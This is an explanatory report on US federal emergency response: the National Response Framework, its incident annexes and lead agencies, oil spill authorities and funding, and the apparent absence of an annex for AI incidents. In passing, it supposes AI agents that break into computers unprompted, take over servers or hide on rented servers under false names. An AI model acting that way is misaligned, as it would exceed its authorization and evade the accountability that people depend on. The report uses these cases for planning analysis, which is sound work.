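# Lead agencies by hazard in the US National Response Framework, and the missing annex for AI incidents

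## What the National Response Framework is and the terms it uses

The National Response Framework (NRF) is the US federal government's general doctrine for responding to all kinds of emergencies and disasters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued the current edition, the fourth, in October 2019. The NRF is accompanied by incident annexes, which are more specific plans for each type of hazard and help determine which agency leads a federal response. Officials can look up the lead agency for a reactor accident or a disease outbreak, but there appears to be no annex for incidents caused by an AI system, such as an AI agent breaking into outside computers without being told to.

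FEMA's *Incident Annexes* (2012), an archived web page, covers biological, nuclear, food and other emergencies but not AI, which is unsurprising given its date. No public annex on AI is known to have appeared since. Agencies don't publish all their operational planning, so this evidence can show at most that no AI annex has been published.

### Local first, federal second

State and local governments handle most emergencies without federal help. A town's fire and police services respond, the county and the state send help if the town runs short, and the federal government comes in if the state runs short too. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) repeats a saying among emergency managers that disaster responses are "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's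 parent department, made this a principle in the framework's third edition, *National Response Framework* (2016): the lowest level of government that can handle a job should handle it.

So the agency "in charge of the federal response" is usually in charge of rather less than the phrase suggests. It directs or coordinates the federal help. The governor still runs the state's response and the mayor still runs the city's. (Oil spills are an exception, since a federal officer can direct the whole response to one.)

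Federal help arrives by one of two routes. The first is the Stafford Act, under which the president declares an "emergency" or, for worse events, a "major disaster". Normally a governor asks for the declaration, which releases federal disaster money. FEMA then leads the federal response. When the president declares a major disaster, he must appoint a Federal Coordinating Officer, who works out which kinds of relief are most urgent, opens field offices and coordinates the relief effort.

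The kind of declaration a president can make depends on how the law defines a disaster. The definition of an emergency that Congress wrote in 1974 ended with a catch-all for any "other catastrophe". President Carter used it for the chemical contamination at Love Canal, New York, in 1978 and for the arrival of Cuban refugees in the Mariel boatlift of 1980. Both declarations led to disputes over whether the law covered more than natural events, and Congress rewrote the definitions in 1988. A major disaster now means a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion. The definition of an emergency is looser and depends mostly on the president's judgement that the states need help. Under these definitions, an explosion at a refinery caused by an AI system could qualify as a major disaster. An AI system emptying bank accounts or taking over servers almost certainly would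 not, though the president might still try to declare an emergency.

The second route is for incidents without a declaration. The Congressional Research Service defines a non-Stafford incident as one that did enough damage to warrant federal assistance but received no declaration, often because it fitted neither definition. Agencies then work mainly from their own statutes and budgets, and the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security can task FEMA with coordinating them. FEMA is deployed this way fairly often. A House subcommittee counted eleven FEMA deployments to non-Stafford disasters across 2022 and 2023; by comparison, FEMA provided assistance for 84 declared emergencies and major disasters in 2023 alone. Deanne Criswell, a former head of FEMA, attributed the demand to the agency's skill at coordinating others. An agency can know its own hazard very well but have little idea how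 to run an operation involving ten other agencies.

An AI incident without physical damage would probably take this second route, but it is unclear how much of FEMA will remain to help. President Trump has suggested dissolving the agency in its current form. In May 2026, a review council he set up proposed changes that would significantly alter FEMA's disaster assistance and mitigation grants. As of June 2026, it was not known what reform, if any, would follow.

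### The framework and the plans under it

The NRF applies on both routes. FEMA's training page *The National Response Framework* describes it as "always in effect", so nobody has to activate it, and officials use as much or as little of it as an incident requires. The 2016 edition used "incident" to cover any actual or potential emergency from any type of threat or hazard, including cyber intrusions. An AI incident would fall within the general framework under that definition, but AI incidents have no plan of their own.

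The framework contains no step-by-step procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Response Framework* (2011) noted of the first edition. It also creates no new powers, so an agency with no legal power to order a data centre offline does not gain one by taking part in an NRF response. DHS wrote in the 2016 edition that nothing in it was meant to alter or impede any agency's use of its authority under existing law.

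Before the attacks of September 2001, the federal government had at least five separate emergency response plans. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 and a February 2003 directive from President George W. Bush required the new DHS to merge them. In December 2004, DHS published the *National Response Plan*, which replaced the Federal Response Plan of 1992 and separate plans for radiological emergencies and domestic terrorism, among others. Hurricane Katrina, in August 2005, was the first catastrophe handled under the new plan, and the response went badly. Critics complained that the plan was bureaucratic, ran to more than 400 pages and set out a confusing federal chain of command. In January 2008, DHS replaced it with the first NRF, which was about 80 pages long. New editions followed in 2013, 2016 and 2019. The 2019 edition drew on the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017 and, according to FEMA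 (2019), gave more attention to private companies and the owners of infrastructure.

Much of the practical work goes through fifteen Emergency Support Functions (ESFs), standing groups of agencies that each supply one kind of help, such as transport, firefighting or medical care, whatever the hazard. FEMA's national coordination centre activates the ones an incident needs, and each has its own procedures and contact lists ready. Under FEMA's *Emergency Support Function Annexes* (2008), the Department of Transportation runs ESF #1, Transportation, which monitors damage to roads and railways, finds alternative routes and manages airspace. ESF #1 does not move people or goods; FEMA provides transport for responders and supplies under ESF #7, the logistics function. In the 2008 annexes, ESF #2, Communications, included protecting and restoring national cyber and information technology resources.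 This covers help with damaged systems but does not specify who should deal with an AI system that is still causing damage.

The Response Federal Interagency Operational Plan (FIOP) sits one level below the NRF and turns its doctrine into operations. Since the 2016 edition, this plan has included the incident annexes, each of which covers all the help that one hazard may require. The ESF annexes, which each cover one kind of help across all hazards, stayed with the NRF. Incident annexes are meant to be lean. For example, the interagency *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operations Plan* (2016) adds what is specific to radiation and avoids repeating the general plans.

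### Five words for an agency's role

The documents use several titles for agencies, which are not interchangeable. "Lead agency" is the loosest. "Coordinating agency" and "cooperating agency" come from the incident annexes, while "primary agency" and "support agency" come from the ESFs, each of which also has a coordinator.

| Title | Where it applies | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | General usage | Takes charge of the federal response to a hazard, whatever title the plan gives it |
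| Coordinating agency | Incident annexes | Provides leadership, expertise and legal authority for specific aspects of the response |
| Cooperating agency | Incident annexes | Helps the coordinating agency with its own expertise and resources |
| ESF coordinator | ESFs | Oversees one function before, during and after an incident |
| Primary agency | ESFs | Has significant authority or resources for a function and organizes federal support within it |
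| Support agency | ESFs | Contributes people, equipment or skills when DHS or the primary agency asks |

An agency can hold several of these titles, and agencies can also share a title. The cyber, nuclear and oil annexes of the National Response Plan each had more than one coordinating agency, and DHS allowed those agencies to share or delegate the responsibilities. The Department of Defense is a support agency to all fifteen ESFs.

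Suppose a chemical plant leaks and several thousand people have to leave their homes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads the federal response to the leak. It tests the air, oversees the cleanup and deals with the company under its own legal authority, without waiting for a presidential declaration. But the evacuees also need beds, meals and buses, which the EPA doesn't have. If the governor asks and the president declares an emergency, FEMA coordinates the agencies and charities that can supply them.

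The EPA is now the lead agency for the hazard and also a primary agency for ESF #10, Oil and Hazardous Materials Response. In that second role, according to FEMA, it works under the Federal Coordinating Officer. Its powers over the cleanup still come from its own statutes. Who is in charge therefore depends on whether the question is about the chemicals or the evacuees.

### What Directive 5 gives the Secretary and the Attorney General

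Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5, which President Bush signed on 28 February 2003, makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incident management. The Secretary coordinates the federal government's resources if any of four conditions holds: a federal agency acting under its own authority has asked for the Secretary's help; state and local authorities are overwhelmed and have asked for federal assistance; more than one federal agency has become substantially involved; or the president has told the Secretary to take over.

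The third condition is not hard to meet, since almost any serious incident involves two agencies. An AI incident that occupied both the FBI and government AI specialists would qualify. On paper, such an incident therefore already has a federal coordinator, but it is unclear who would provide technical leadership. The 2004 annexes named coordinating agencies to lead specific parts of the response to their hazards, while DHS remained responsible for managing the incident as a whole. For AI, DHS has that overall responsibility, but no coordinating agency seems to have been named.

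The directive gives the Attorney General lead responsibility for criminal investigations of terrorist acts and threats within federal jurisdiction, and for related intelligence collection inside the United States. In practice the FBI does this work. After a bombing, the Secretary coordinates rescue and relief while the Attorney General runs the investigation, and the directive requires the two to arrange how their departments will cooperate. The directive leaves the Attorney General's existing powers over other federal crimes unchanged, but gives him no special lead on them. An AI agent that attacks computers on its own initiative does not fit the term "terrorist act" well, unless a person started it for that purpose.

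Hurricane Katrina showed what can go wrong when a plan adds an office to those already established by law. The National Response Plan had created a Principal Federal Official to represent the Secretary of Homeland Security at the scene. Michael Brown, then the director of FEMA, held that post during the hurricane, while William Lokey was the Federal Coordinating Officer for Louisiana under the Stafford Act. To some observers, including DHS's own inspector general, two people seemed to be running the relief operation. DHS kept the new post in the 2008 framework, but Congress then barred the use of federal funds for it in Stafford Act incidents. A later FEMA administrator, Craig Fugate, told a House subcommittee that DHS would no longer use it in those incidents. The Federal Coordinating Officer, a post Congress had created by statute, survived. An "AI incident coordinator" created by an annex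 could be vulnerable in the same way as the Principal Federal Official, because it too would rest on a plan rather than a statute.

### The Unified Coordination Group

When several agencies have legal authority over the same incident, they usually work through a Unified Coordination Group (UCG), a temporary body in which their senior officials make decisions jointly. In a Stafford Act incident, the UCG normally includes the Federal Coordinating Officer and a state counterpart. Other members join because they have authority or major responsibilities in that incident, so the membership changes from one incident to the next.

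The UCG follows an approach from the National Incident Management System, the standard set of command arrangements on which the NRF relies. Participants agree on a single set of objectives and work to a single plan. Each member keeps its own chain of command and is supposed to keep its full legal authority. This makes it much easier to get agencies to join, since none has to accept another as its superior.

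It also means that no member can overrule the rest. If the leak at the chemical plant turns out to be sabotage, the FBI may want the damaged tank left untouched as evidence while the EPA wants to empty it before nightfall. The two agencies have to settle that in the group. If they can't, the dispute goes up to their departments and perhaps to the White House while the tank keeps leaking.

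## How a hazard gets its own annex, and what force the annex has

By March 2023, five types of incident had annexes under FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023): food and agriculture, biological, power outage, nuclear/radiological and oil/chemical. A separate plan, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP), covers cyberattacks and serves much the same purpose as an annex.

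| Plan | Lead agency | Main legal basis | When it applies | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS); the FBI leads the law enforcement side of a suspected attack | Public Health Service Act | HHS judges that it needs, or will need, help from other agencies | May 2023 |
| Nuclear/radiological | Depends on who owns or licenses the material | Atomic Energy Act, among others | Any nuclear or radiological incident except nuclear war | May 2023, with corrections in June 2023 |
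| Oil/chemical | EPA or Coast Guard | National Contingency Plan (NCP), a federal regulation, and the statutes behind it | An actual or threatened release of oil or a hazardous substance | Successor to the June 2016 version |
| Food and agriculture | HHS or the Department of Agriculture, depending on the incident | Food safety and animal health statutes | In an older version, an emergency declaration by either department's secretary, or a state's request | On FEMA's list in March 2023 |
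| Power outage | Department of Energy for federal help with restoring power; FEMA for lifesaving | The Energy Department's responsibility for the energy sector; Stafford Act | A long outage, of more than 72 hours, with effects severe enough to need federal help | January 2025 |
| Cyber (NCIRP) | Split by task between the Justice Department, DHS and the intelligence agencies | Presidential Policy Directive 41 | A "significant" cyber incident | 2016; draft revision December 2024 |

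None of these plans makes one agency responsible for every part of a hazard. Even in an epidemic, where HHS has the clearest lead, the FBI takes over part of the work if someone may have released the pathogen on purpose. For food incidents, FEMA says the lead agency varies with the nature of the incident and its effects. If a single agency handled all AI incidents, AI would be the only hazard with that arrangement.

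The public list is also incomplete. FEMA names another annex, on protecting key leaders and special events, but doesn't publish it. That annex belongs to a separate operational plan for protection.

### How the annexes moved

The first incident annex dates from February 1997, although incident annexes are usually traced to the National Response Plan of 2004. FEMA's *Terrorism* (1997), a notice of change to the older Federal Response Plan, added a 22-page Terrorism Incident Annex to carry out a directive that President Clinton had already issued on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

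The 2004 plan turned this one-off into a standard format, with places for seven annexes: biological, catastrophic, cyber, food and agriculture, nuclear/radiological, oil and hazardous materials, and terrorism. The food and agriculture annex was only a title, with a note that the text would come in a later version.

After the NRF replaced the plan in 2008, FEMA issued new versions of four of these annexes and added one on mass evacuation. The oil annex disappeared, superseded, according to FEMA (2012), by the annex for ESF #10 (oil and hazardous materials). In June 2016 oil and chemicals got an incident annex again, this time under the operational plans.

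The other annexes were moving the same way. FEMA's *Federal Interagency Operational Plans*, a web page from that period, lists the October 2016 nuclear annex under the response plan. A diagram in the National Response Team's *Oil/Chemical Incident Annex of the National Response Framework* (2016) shows the biological, nuclear and oil/chemical annexes there too. In 2023 FEMA merged the response and recovery plans, and the annexes are now attached to the combined plan.

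The 2023 list no longer has annexes for catastrophic incidents, mass evacuation or terrorism, although the biological and nuclear annexes now have their own parts on deliberate attacks. A hazard can evidently lose or regain its annex without becoming more or less dangerous.

### What goes into an annex

In 2004, DHS asked for annexes with four parts: policies, situation, concept of operations and responsibilities. The current annexes are much longer and are organized roughly like a military operations order, from situation and mission through execution to administration and communications. The biological and nuclear annexes have very similar contents pages, so it is fairly clear what the drafters of a new annex would have to fill in.

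An annex opens with its purpose, which is mostly a formality. The scope takes more thought because it determines which events the annex leaves out. The US government's interagency nuclear annex applies to incidents of any size or cause but not to acts of nuclear war. FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) leaves animal diseases to the food annex unless they endanger people. FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025) covers federal help during a long blackout but not the utilities' repair work. Drafters of an AI annex would have to decide, for example, whether it covers a criminal who uses an AI tool to break into a bank, or only an AI agent that breaks in without being told to.

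Facts and planning assumptions come next. Facts are what planners know to be true, and assumptions are what they treat as true so that planning can continue. One of FEMA's general assumptions is that responders will have an incomplete picture of the situation. The 2004 instructions went further and called for each annex to describe what agencies would do if a key assumption failed, such as when they lost contact with senior decision-makers. That would be a sensible requirement for AI incidents too, since an incident might affect the systems responders use to communicate.

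The annex then lists the legal authorities that agencies can use. In the nuclear annex, these range from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to international conventions on reporting nuclear accidents.

The concept of operations describes how the response is supposed to run. For a radiation incident, a federal On-Scene Coordinator (OSC), the kind of official who also takes charge of oil spills, may go to the scene and judge how much federal help it needs. The US government's interagency annex gives four possible arrangements:

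- Local responders manage without a federal response.
- Agencies with authority at the scene form a Unified Command, in which they agree on joint objectives.
- The Unified Command also draws on the ESFs.
- The president makes a Stafford Act declaration and the response takes the form used for major disasters.

This lets the response grow without officials having to switch to a different plan halfway through.

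Officials have some discretion over when to activate an annex. HHS decides, after consulting other agencies, whether a biological incident needs their support, and agencies can act under the biological incident annex with or without a declaration from the president or the health secretary. The power outage annex lists features of a blackout that might lead states to ask for federal help, including that it covers several states, leaves millions of people without electricity and cuts off services such as water and communications. FEMA expects such an outage to have "some or all" of these features, so officials still have to use their judgement. FEMA also lets them use parts of the annex in smaller outages.

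The remaining parts cover roles and resources. The biological annex describes the federal departments' roles one by one, then inventories specialised teams and equipment over about 17 pages. The power annex includes a list of modelling tools. The annexes also have a section on funding, but they provide no money themselves. The nuclear annex refers planners to the Stafford Act, the Defense Production Act and the Economy Act, which lets one agency pay another for its services.

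Agencies can publish an annex before they have resolved everything. The biological annex came out in May 2023 with blank placeholders for the process for allocating public health resources and for an addendum on toxins. An appendix lists outstanding policy issues, including how to decide which workers and members of the public should get protective equipment and medical treatments first, a question that had come up three years earlier during COVID-19. An AI annex could likewise be published with important questions still open, which would make it easier to produce but less useful when one of those questions came up.

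### Who writes, approves and revises it

FEMA's National Planning Branch answers questions about the biological, nuclear, oil/chemical and power annexes. This suggests that FEMA coordinates the drafting, and that the agencies that know each hazard supply much of the content. DHS controls distribution. The biological annex includes instructions not to post it on any public website, although FEMA has since posted it on its own.

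Agreement between departments matters because FEMA cannot order the others to take part. In 2004, the departments signed the letter of agreement that appears at the front of the National Response Plan. According to DHS, they committed to changing their own emergency plans to match the Plan, using their powers and programmes in line with it, and keeping their staff ready through exercises.

Today FEMA is supposed to review the operational plan every four years with the other agencies. Significant changes go to a senior-level review across the federal government. FEMA allows for the process to produce new incident-specific annexes, including classified ones, so it is the usual opportunity to add an annex for a hazard that has never had one. Counting from the 2023 edition, the next review would be due in 2027.

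The annexes change more slowly. The biological annex has editions from 2008, 2017 and 2023, and the nuclear one from 2008, 2016 and 2023. Small corrections can be quick, as when officials fixed a passage about radiation zones in the nuclear annex about a month after it came out. But full editions have come six to nine years apart, which is a long time in AI. An annex written in 2017, for example, would have contained nothing useful about autonomous AI agents.

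Old plans can also stay in use after they lapse. The 2023 nuclear annex formally rescinds the 1996 Federal Radiological Emergency Response Plan. A footnote says that the plan had already lapsed in 2004 and that planners should stop referring to it, presumably because some still were.

### An annex cannot create new powers

An annex records powers that agencies already hold and arranges how they will use them together. Like the NRF, it can't create new ones. The clearest evidence is in the 2023 operational plan, where FEMA sets out the three ways in which a federal agency can acquire command at the scene of an incident:

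- **Statutory authority.** Congress has given the agency the power to direct the response. The EPA and the Coast Guard can command resources to stop an oil spill on this basis.
- **Jurisdictional authority.** The incident is on property under the agency's control, such as a fire in a national forest.
- **Delegated authority.** A state or local government hands over command. During the Colorado floods of 2013, local governments did this for some search and rescue work.

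Being named in an annex is not on the list.

The biological, nuclear and power outage annexes also carry a version of the NRF's disclaimer that the document "does not alter or impede" agencies' use of their existing authority. Read literally, that wording protects existing powers without ruling out new ones, but the only sources of power the annexes identify are the laws, orders and directives they list. The nuclear annex adds that agencies may take independent emergency action under their own statutes, so an agency with the legal power to act doesn't need authorization from the annex.

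The title of lead agency works similarly. FEMA traces it to statutes and presidential directives, especially Presidential Policy Directive 44, which provides for lead agencies for specific types of incident. The president may name a single lead in a novel or very complex incident, where it may be unclear who has authority. That agency appoints a senior official, decides which other agencies need to take part, sets priorities and speaks to the public. The other agencies keep their own powers and use them in coordination with the lead.

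This matters for AI because the existing assignments are unlikely to cover a new type of incident. If the president named a lead agency, an annex could record the choice and work out the details. But an agency named only in the annex, without a statute or directive behind it, would depend on the other agencies' goodwill as soon as they disagreed.

Under the power outage annex, the Department of Energy coordinates federal help with restoring electricity, but the utility companies keep operational control of the repairs. The annex doesn't let the department take over a power station. An AI annex similarly wouldn't let federal agencies take over a company's servers. The agencies could agree on whom to call and what help to offer, but they would need some other law to compel the company to do anything.

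Oil and chemical spills are different only because the plan underneath their annex, the NCP, is a federal regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills* explains that the NRF applies the NCP as the operational plan for that part of an incident. The legal force comes from the regulation and the statutes behind it, and would remain if FEMA withdrew the annex.

Annexes still matter. In the first hours of an emergency, officials have little time to compare statutes, so in practice they may rely on the annex to tell them which agency to call. An assignment can also have legal consequences. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the president to ensure that agencies with responsibilities under the national response plan could meet national preparedness goals and developed their own operational plans. The Congressional Research Service describes this duty as applying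 to agencies with assignments in the plan. An assignment can therefore give an agency more to prepare for, even though it gives the agency no more power.

### The annex Congress ordered in 2022

Congress has already ordered one annex broad enough to cover AI, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which it passed as part of the defence authorisation act for 2023. The Act deals with events that could seriously damage human civilisation. The threats it covers include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and accidental or deliberate threats from the development and use of emerging technologies, which plainly include AI.

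The Act required DHS and FEMA to assess these risks, and required DHS to supplement the federal operational plans with an "enhanced catastrophic incident annex". The annex had to contain a strategy for protecting the health, safety and welfare of civilians after a catastrophe.

RAND, a research organisation, carried out the assessment for DHS and published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covered six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe, but also considered whether AI systems could destabilise governments and economies or leave people disempowered. There is a case for dealing with AI in the existing biological, nuclear and cyber plans if it mostly amplifies other hazards, but those plans leave a gap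 if responders could have to stop an AI system itself.

The fate of the annex is less clear. FEMA's March 2023 operational plan has five annexes, none of them a catastrophic annex, but it was published only about three months after the Act became law, too soon to tell whether DHS would comply. A completed annex would provide a strategy for feeding, sheltering and treating people after almost any catastrophe, including one caused by an AI system, but it would not settle who should find the system, work out what it was doing and shut it down.

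### The plans above the annexes are under review

The documents that an AI annex would build on may change. In March 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14239 to give states and local governments a larger part in preparedness. The order required the national security adviser to review all national preparedness and response policies and recommend revisions that would, among other things, move away from an "all-hazards" approach. It also required DHS to propose changes to the overlapping lists of functions, including the ESFs, that federal agencies use in emergencies.

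That would be a major change from the all-hazards approach, which the Congressional Research Service traces to President Bush's 2003 directive. Because the annexes leave out anything the general plan covers, withdrawing or replacing that plan could leave them with large gaps. But a government that plans around particular risks would presumably want more plans for particular hazards, and AI would be an obvious candidate. The order itself asked for recommendations and did not repeal the NRF or any annex.

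FEMA's own future is also uncertain. Trump ordered a "full-scale review" in Executive Order 14180, which led to the FEMA Review Council's proposals on grants in its final report of 7 May 2026. Some members of Congress have gone further. According to the Congressional Research Service, some bills would make FEMA an independent cabinet-level agency, while others would abolish it and send disaster money to the states as block grants.

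FEMA maintains the annexes, and in a long blackout it coordinates lifesaving while the Department of Energy deals with the grid. If FEMA were abolished, another agency would have to take on both jobs. The Department of Energy would still be responsible for the power system, and HHS would still have its public health statutes, but neither was set up to organise food and shelter for several million people.

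## Oil and chemical spills, where the lead agency has statutory powers and a fund

Congress gave the EPA and the Coast Guard direct authority to take charge of an oil or chemical spill, along with money they can spend on the first day. They don't need a disaster declaration, a governor's request or the consent of other agencies. The National Contingency Plan (NCP), the regulation on which the oil and chemical annex is based, contains the details.

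The *National Oil and Hazardous Substances Pollution Contingency Plan* (NCP) (eCFR, 2024) is a federal regulation based on the Clean Water Act and the 1980 hazardous substances law usually called Superfund. The EPA can amend the NCP, but it must coordinate changes with other agencies, including FEMA, and then publish them for public comment. Officials can revise an incident annex through a much simpler process.

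The NCP applies automatically when oil is discharged into US waters or onto their shorelines, or when hazardous substances are released into the environment. Its definition of "discharge" includes a substantial threat of one, so federal officials can step in before any oil spills.

### From the first call to the assessment

If a storage tank at a riverside fuel depot splits and diesel runs into the river, the person in charge of the depot must immediately call the National Response Center, which the Coast Guard runs in Washington. If the call doesn't get through, the depot can report to the nearest Coast Guard unit, but it must still notify the Center as soon as possible, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, *Phase I—Discovery or notification* (2025). Failing to report is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Oil and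 Hazardous Substance Liability* (2026). For chemicals, the duty to report starts at a set quantity for each substance (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

The Center telephones the OSC, the federal official who will run the response, and the OSC makes sure the affected states know. The Center also passes the report to other federal agencies that have asked for them. If the spill could become a major disaster, the Center alerts FEMA at once, according to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher that reprints the rules. Because one call reaches all of these agencies, the depot doesn't need to know which one is responsible for its stretch of river.

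The agencies don't need to discuss it either, because the EPA and the Coast Guard designate OSCs in advance for every part of the country. The Coast Guard covers the coastal zone and the EPA covers the inland zone. The coastal zone includes the Great Lakes and certain ports on inland rivers, as well as the land, groundwater and air close to those waters. The two agencies agree on the exact boundaries and record them in regional plans. The diesel spill would therefore go to the EPA, unless the depot was in one of the listed river ports.

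The Departments of Defense and Energy are exceptions, because they provide the OSC for hazardous substances released from their own facilities and vessels. This makes sense when the site is classified or contains munitions, but it means the department responsible for the release also leads the response.

The OSC may be hours away when a spill is reported. Under the rule in J. J. Keller's *Response operations* (2025), the first federal official to arrive from any agency on the National Response Team, the standing interagency body for spills, can begin the response and should coordinate it. That official needs the OSC's authorization to commit money from the federal fund.

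The OSC then investigates how much has spilled, what it is, where it came from and whom or what it threatens. Under the rule as J. J. Keller reproduces it, the OSC classifies the spill by size (minor, medium or major) and by type. The type matters more, because the OSC has different duties when a spill poses a "substantial threat to the public health or welfare".

### Monitoring, directing and taking over

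The government usually prefers the depot's owner to clean up the diesel, and under the rules, the OSC should keep encouraging this where practicable. In a small spill, the owner hires a contractor and the OSC monitors the work. If the contractor is slow or puts its floating barriers in the wrong place, the OSC can start directing it. The OSC can also take over the cleanup and hire other contractors with federal money.

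According to J. J. Keller, the OSC can direct "all federal, state, and private actions" to remove a spill, so a state agency's boats and crews can come under federal direction. The OSC can also destroy a leaking ship if necessary, by whatever means are available. By contrast, no agency can overrule another in the interagency groups that handle most other incidents.

The OSC can normally choose how much control to exercise. But if a spill poses a substantial threat to public health or welfare, the OSC must direct the whole response. The definition covers fish, wildlife and beaches as well as people, so an OSC would almost certainly have to direct the response to a large coastal spill. Even then, the spiller can continue to do the work and pay for it under federal orders.

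Most of these powers come from section 311 of the Clean Water Act, as amended by the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

| Provision | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Clean Water Act, section 311(b)(5) | The spiller's duty to report |
| Section 311(c) | The power to remove a spill, to monitor or direct everyone else's work, and to destroy a ship; the duty to direct the response to a substantial threat |
| Section 311(d) | The requirement for a National Contingency Plan |
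| Section 311(e) | Orders to the responsible party, and court action, when the threat is imminent and substantial |
| Section 311(j) | Area committees, area plans and companies' own response plans |
| Oil Pollution Act, section 1002 | The spiller's liability for cleanup costs and damages |
| Oil Pollution Act, sections 1012 and 6002 | What the federal fund can pay for, and how much is available without a new vote in Congress |

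The Superfund law gives the government similar powers over chemical releases that never reach the water. Congress gave both sets of powers to the president, who delegated them to the agencies.

An oil cleanup ends when the OSC, after consulting the governors of the affected states, determines that removal is complete. The OSC also has to document the costs so that the government can recover them. A chemical site may take much longer. If it is on the national list of the worst contaminated sites, a remedial project manager handles the long-term cleanup. This handover is often within the same agency, which makes it simpler than one between departments.

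### What the Exxon Valdez changed

The present arrangement owes much to the *Exxon Valdez* spill. On 24 March 1989, the tanker struck Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alaska requested a Stafford Act declaration, but President George H. W. Bush refused.

The mayor of Valdez, John Devens, later told a House subcommittee that federal officials regarded the spill as a man-made disaster and therefore not FEMA's responsibility. That was a reasonable reading of the 1988 definition of "major disaster", though the looser definition of "emergency" might have covered the spill. FEMA had a seat on the National Response Team, but the Congressional Research Service found that it had no other part in coordinating the response.

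Congress responded by strengthening the separate system for oil spills, through the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990, rather than widening the Stafford Act to cover them. Before then, the president could arrange for the removal of oil unless he determined that the ship's owner would do it properly. The Act required federal officials to direct the response to the most threatening spills, whatever the owner was doing. It also created the area committees and required tankers and oil facilities to have plans for a worst-case spill.

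The Act replaced the existing federal liability rules with a single set. A spiller can now be liable for cleanup costs, damage to natural resources and some economic losses, such as a fishing business's lost profits. Spillers have only a few defences, including an act of war and an act of God, but the law often caps the amount owed.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), Congress established a cleanup fund, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, in 1986, along with a tax on oil to pay for it. But the tax took effect only on 1 January 1990, nine months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. The 1990 Act then moved money from older liability funds into the new one.

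### What the fund can pay

The Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center manages the fund, which held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 financial year. The U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* lets the government use up to $50 million a year without a new appropriation to remove oil and begin assessing the damage to natural resources. If that isn't enough, the Coast Guard can take advances of up to $100 million each. It then has 30 days to tell Congress how much it took and why.

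The Coast Guard used to be allowed only one advance, which explains the limit of $150 million a year that the Congressional Research Service still gave in 2025. Congress made an exception in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon well was leaking, and allowed several advances for that spill alone. In December 2022, Congress allowed several advances for any spill.

OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery*, a published budget record, lists emergency advances of $75 million and $45 million for the 2026 financial year. With the regular $50 million, the total is $170 million before automatic budget cuts, which is more than the old rule would have allowed. The OpenOMB records also include an advance for continued cleanup after the August 2025 explosion at Smitty's Supply, an oil products company.

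The same 2022 law also raised the fund's spending limit for a single incident from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, of which no more than $750 million can go toward damage to natural resources. Congress set the limit so that one disaster couldn't empty the fund. At the 2024 balance, a spill that reached the limit would use less than a sixth of the money.

In principle, the spiller pays all this back, and the recovered money returns to the fund. In practice the government often has trouble finding anyone to bill. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*, which dates from before the 2022 change, reported that OSCs could not identify the source or a responsible party in nearly half of spills. At that time the government was recovering only $7 million to $14 million a year. (An AI agent running on rented servers under a false name could leave investigators with the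 same problem.)

The fund therefore needs other income. For most of its history the main source was the oil tax, most recently 9 cents a barrel, which was due to expire at the end of 2025. Flow Water Advocates' *Congress must reinstate the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)*, a campaign article, reports that producers are no longer paying the tax in 2026. The group worries that the Line 5 pipeline could rupture and pollute the Great Lakes.

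Interest on the fund's balance makes this less urgent. The fund earned $362 million in interest in the 2024 financial year, more than the government had recently been spending from it. It should also receive $76 million a year until 2031 from a Deepwater Horizon penalty settlement. The fund can probably cover ordinary years without the tax. But if a company caused a huge spill and couldn't pay for it, the $1.5 billion limit would restrict spending well before the fund ran out.

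### Teams and plans that exist before the spill

An OSC can draw on existing national and regional teams. The National Response Team brings together the federal agencies with a role in spill response and helps set policy. Regional response teams do similar work closer to the scene and include the states. If the members of a regional team can't agree, or can't work out what the NCP requires, they can refer the question to the national team "for advice", according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The OSC still directs the response.

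Area committees of qualified staff from federal, state and local agencies write the most local contingency plans. Each plan covers one area and must provide for removing a worst-case spill. Writing it gives the people who would work together in an emergency a reason to meet beforehand.

Some companies must also have approved response plans. If a spill is a worst case, or threatens to become one, the OSC puts the worst-case part of the area plan into effect and requires the company to carry out the matching part of its own plan, if it must have one. Under the rule in J. J. Keller's *Response to worst case discharges* (2025), the OSC also notifies the National Strike Force Coordination Center, which coordinates the use of public and private crews and equipment. The Strike Force is a group of specialised Coast Guard teams.

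Each Coast Guard district also has a response group made up of the staff and equipment in its ports, including firefighting gear, with more equipment stored in advance. The OSC can also call on scientific advisers and the Navy's salvage experts. Maintaining these resources between spills is expensive, but they need to be ready because floating barriers and skimmers are of little use if they arrive a week late.

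### With and without ESF #10

Most spills never involve the disaster system. The on-scene coordinator works under the National Contingency Plan, the spiller or the fund pays, and FEMA has little to do. Emergency Support Function #10, which covers oil and hazardous materials, becomes important when a spill is part of a larger incident.

A hurricane that floods a city may also break open fuel tanks, sweep away drums of chemicals and sink boats carrying fuel. If the president declares a major disaster and FEMA activates ESF #10, the EPA coordinates that function, with the Coast Guard as the other primary agency. FEMA can assign them work and pay for it with disaster money. The Federal Coordinating Officer then has to fit the cleanup in with rescue, shelter and restoring power.

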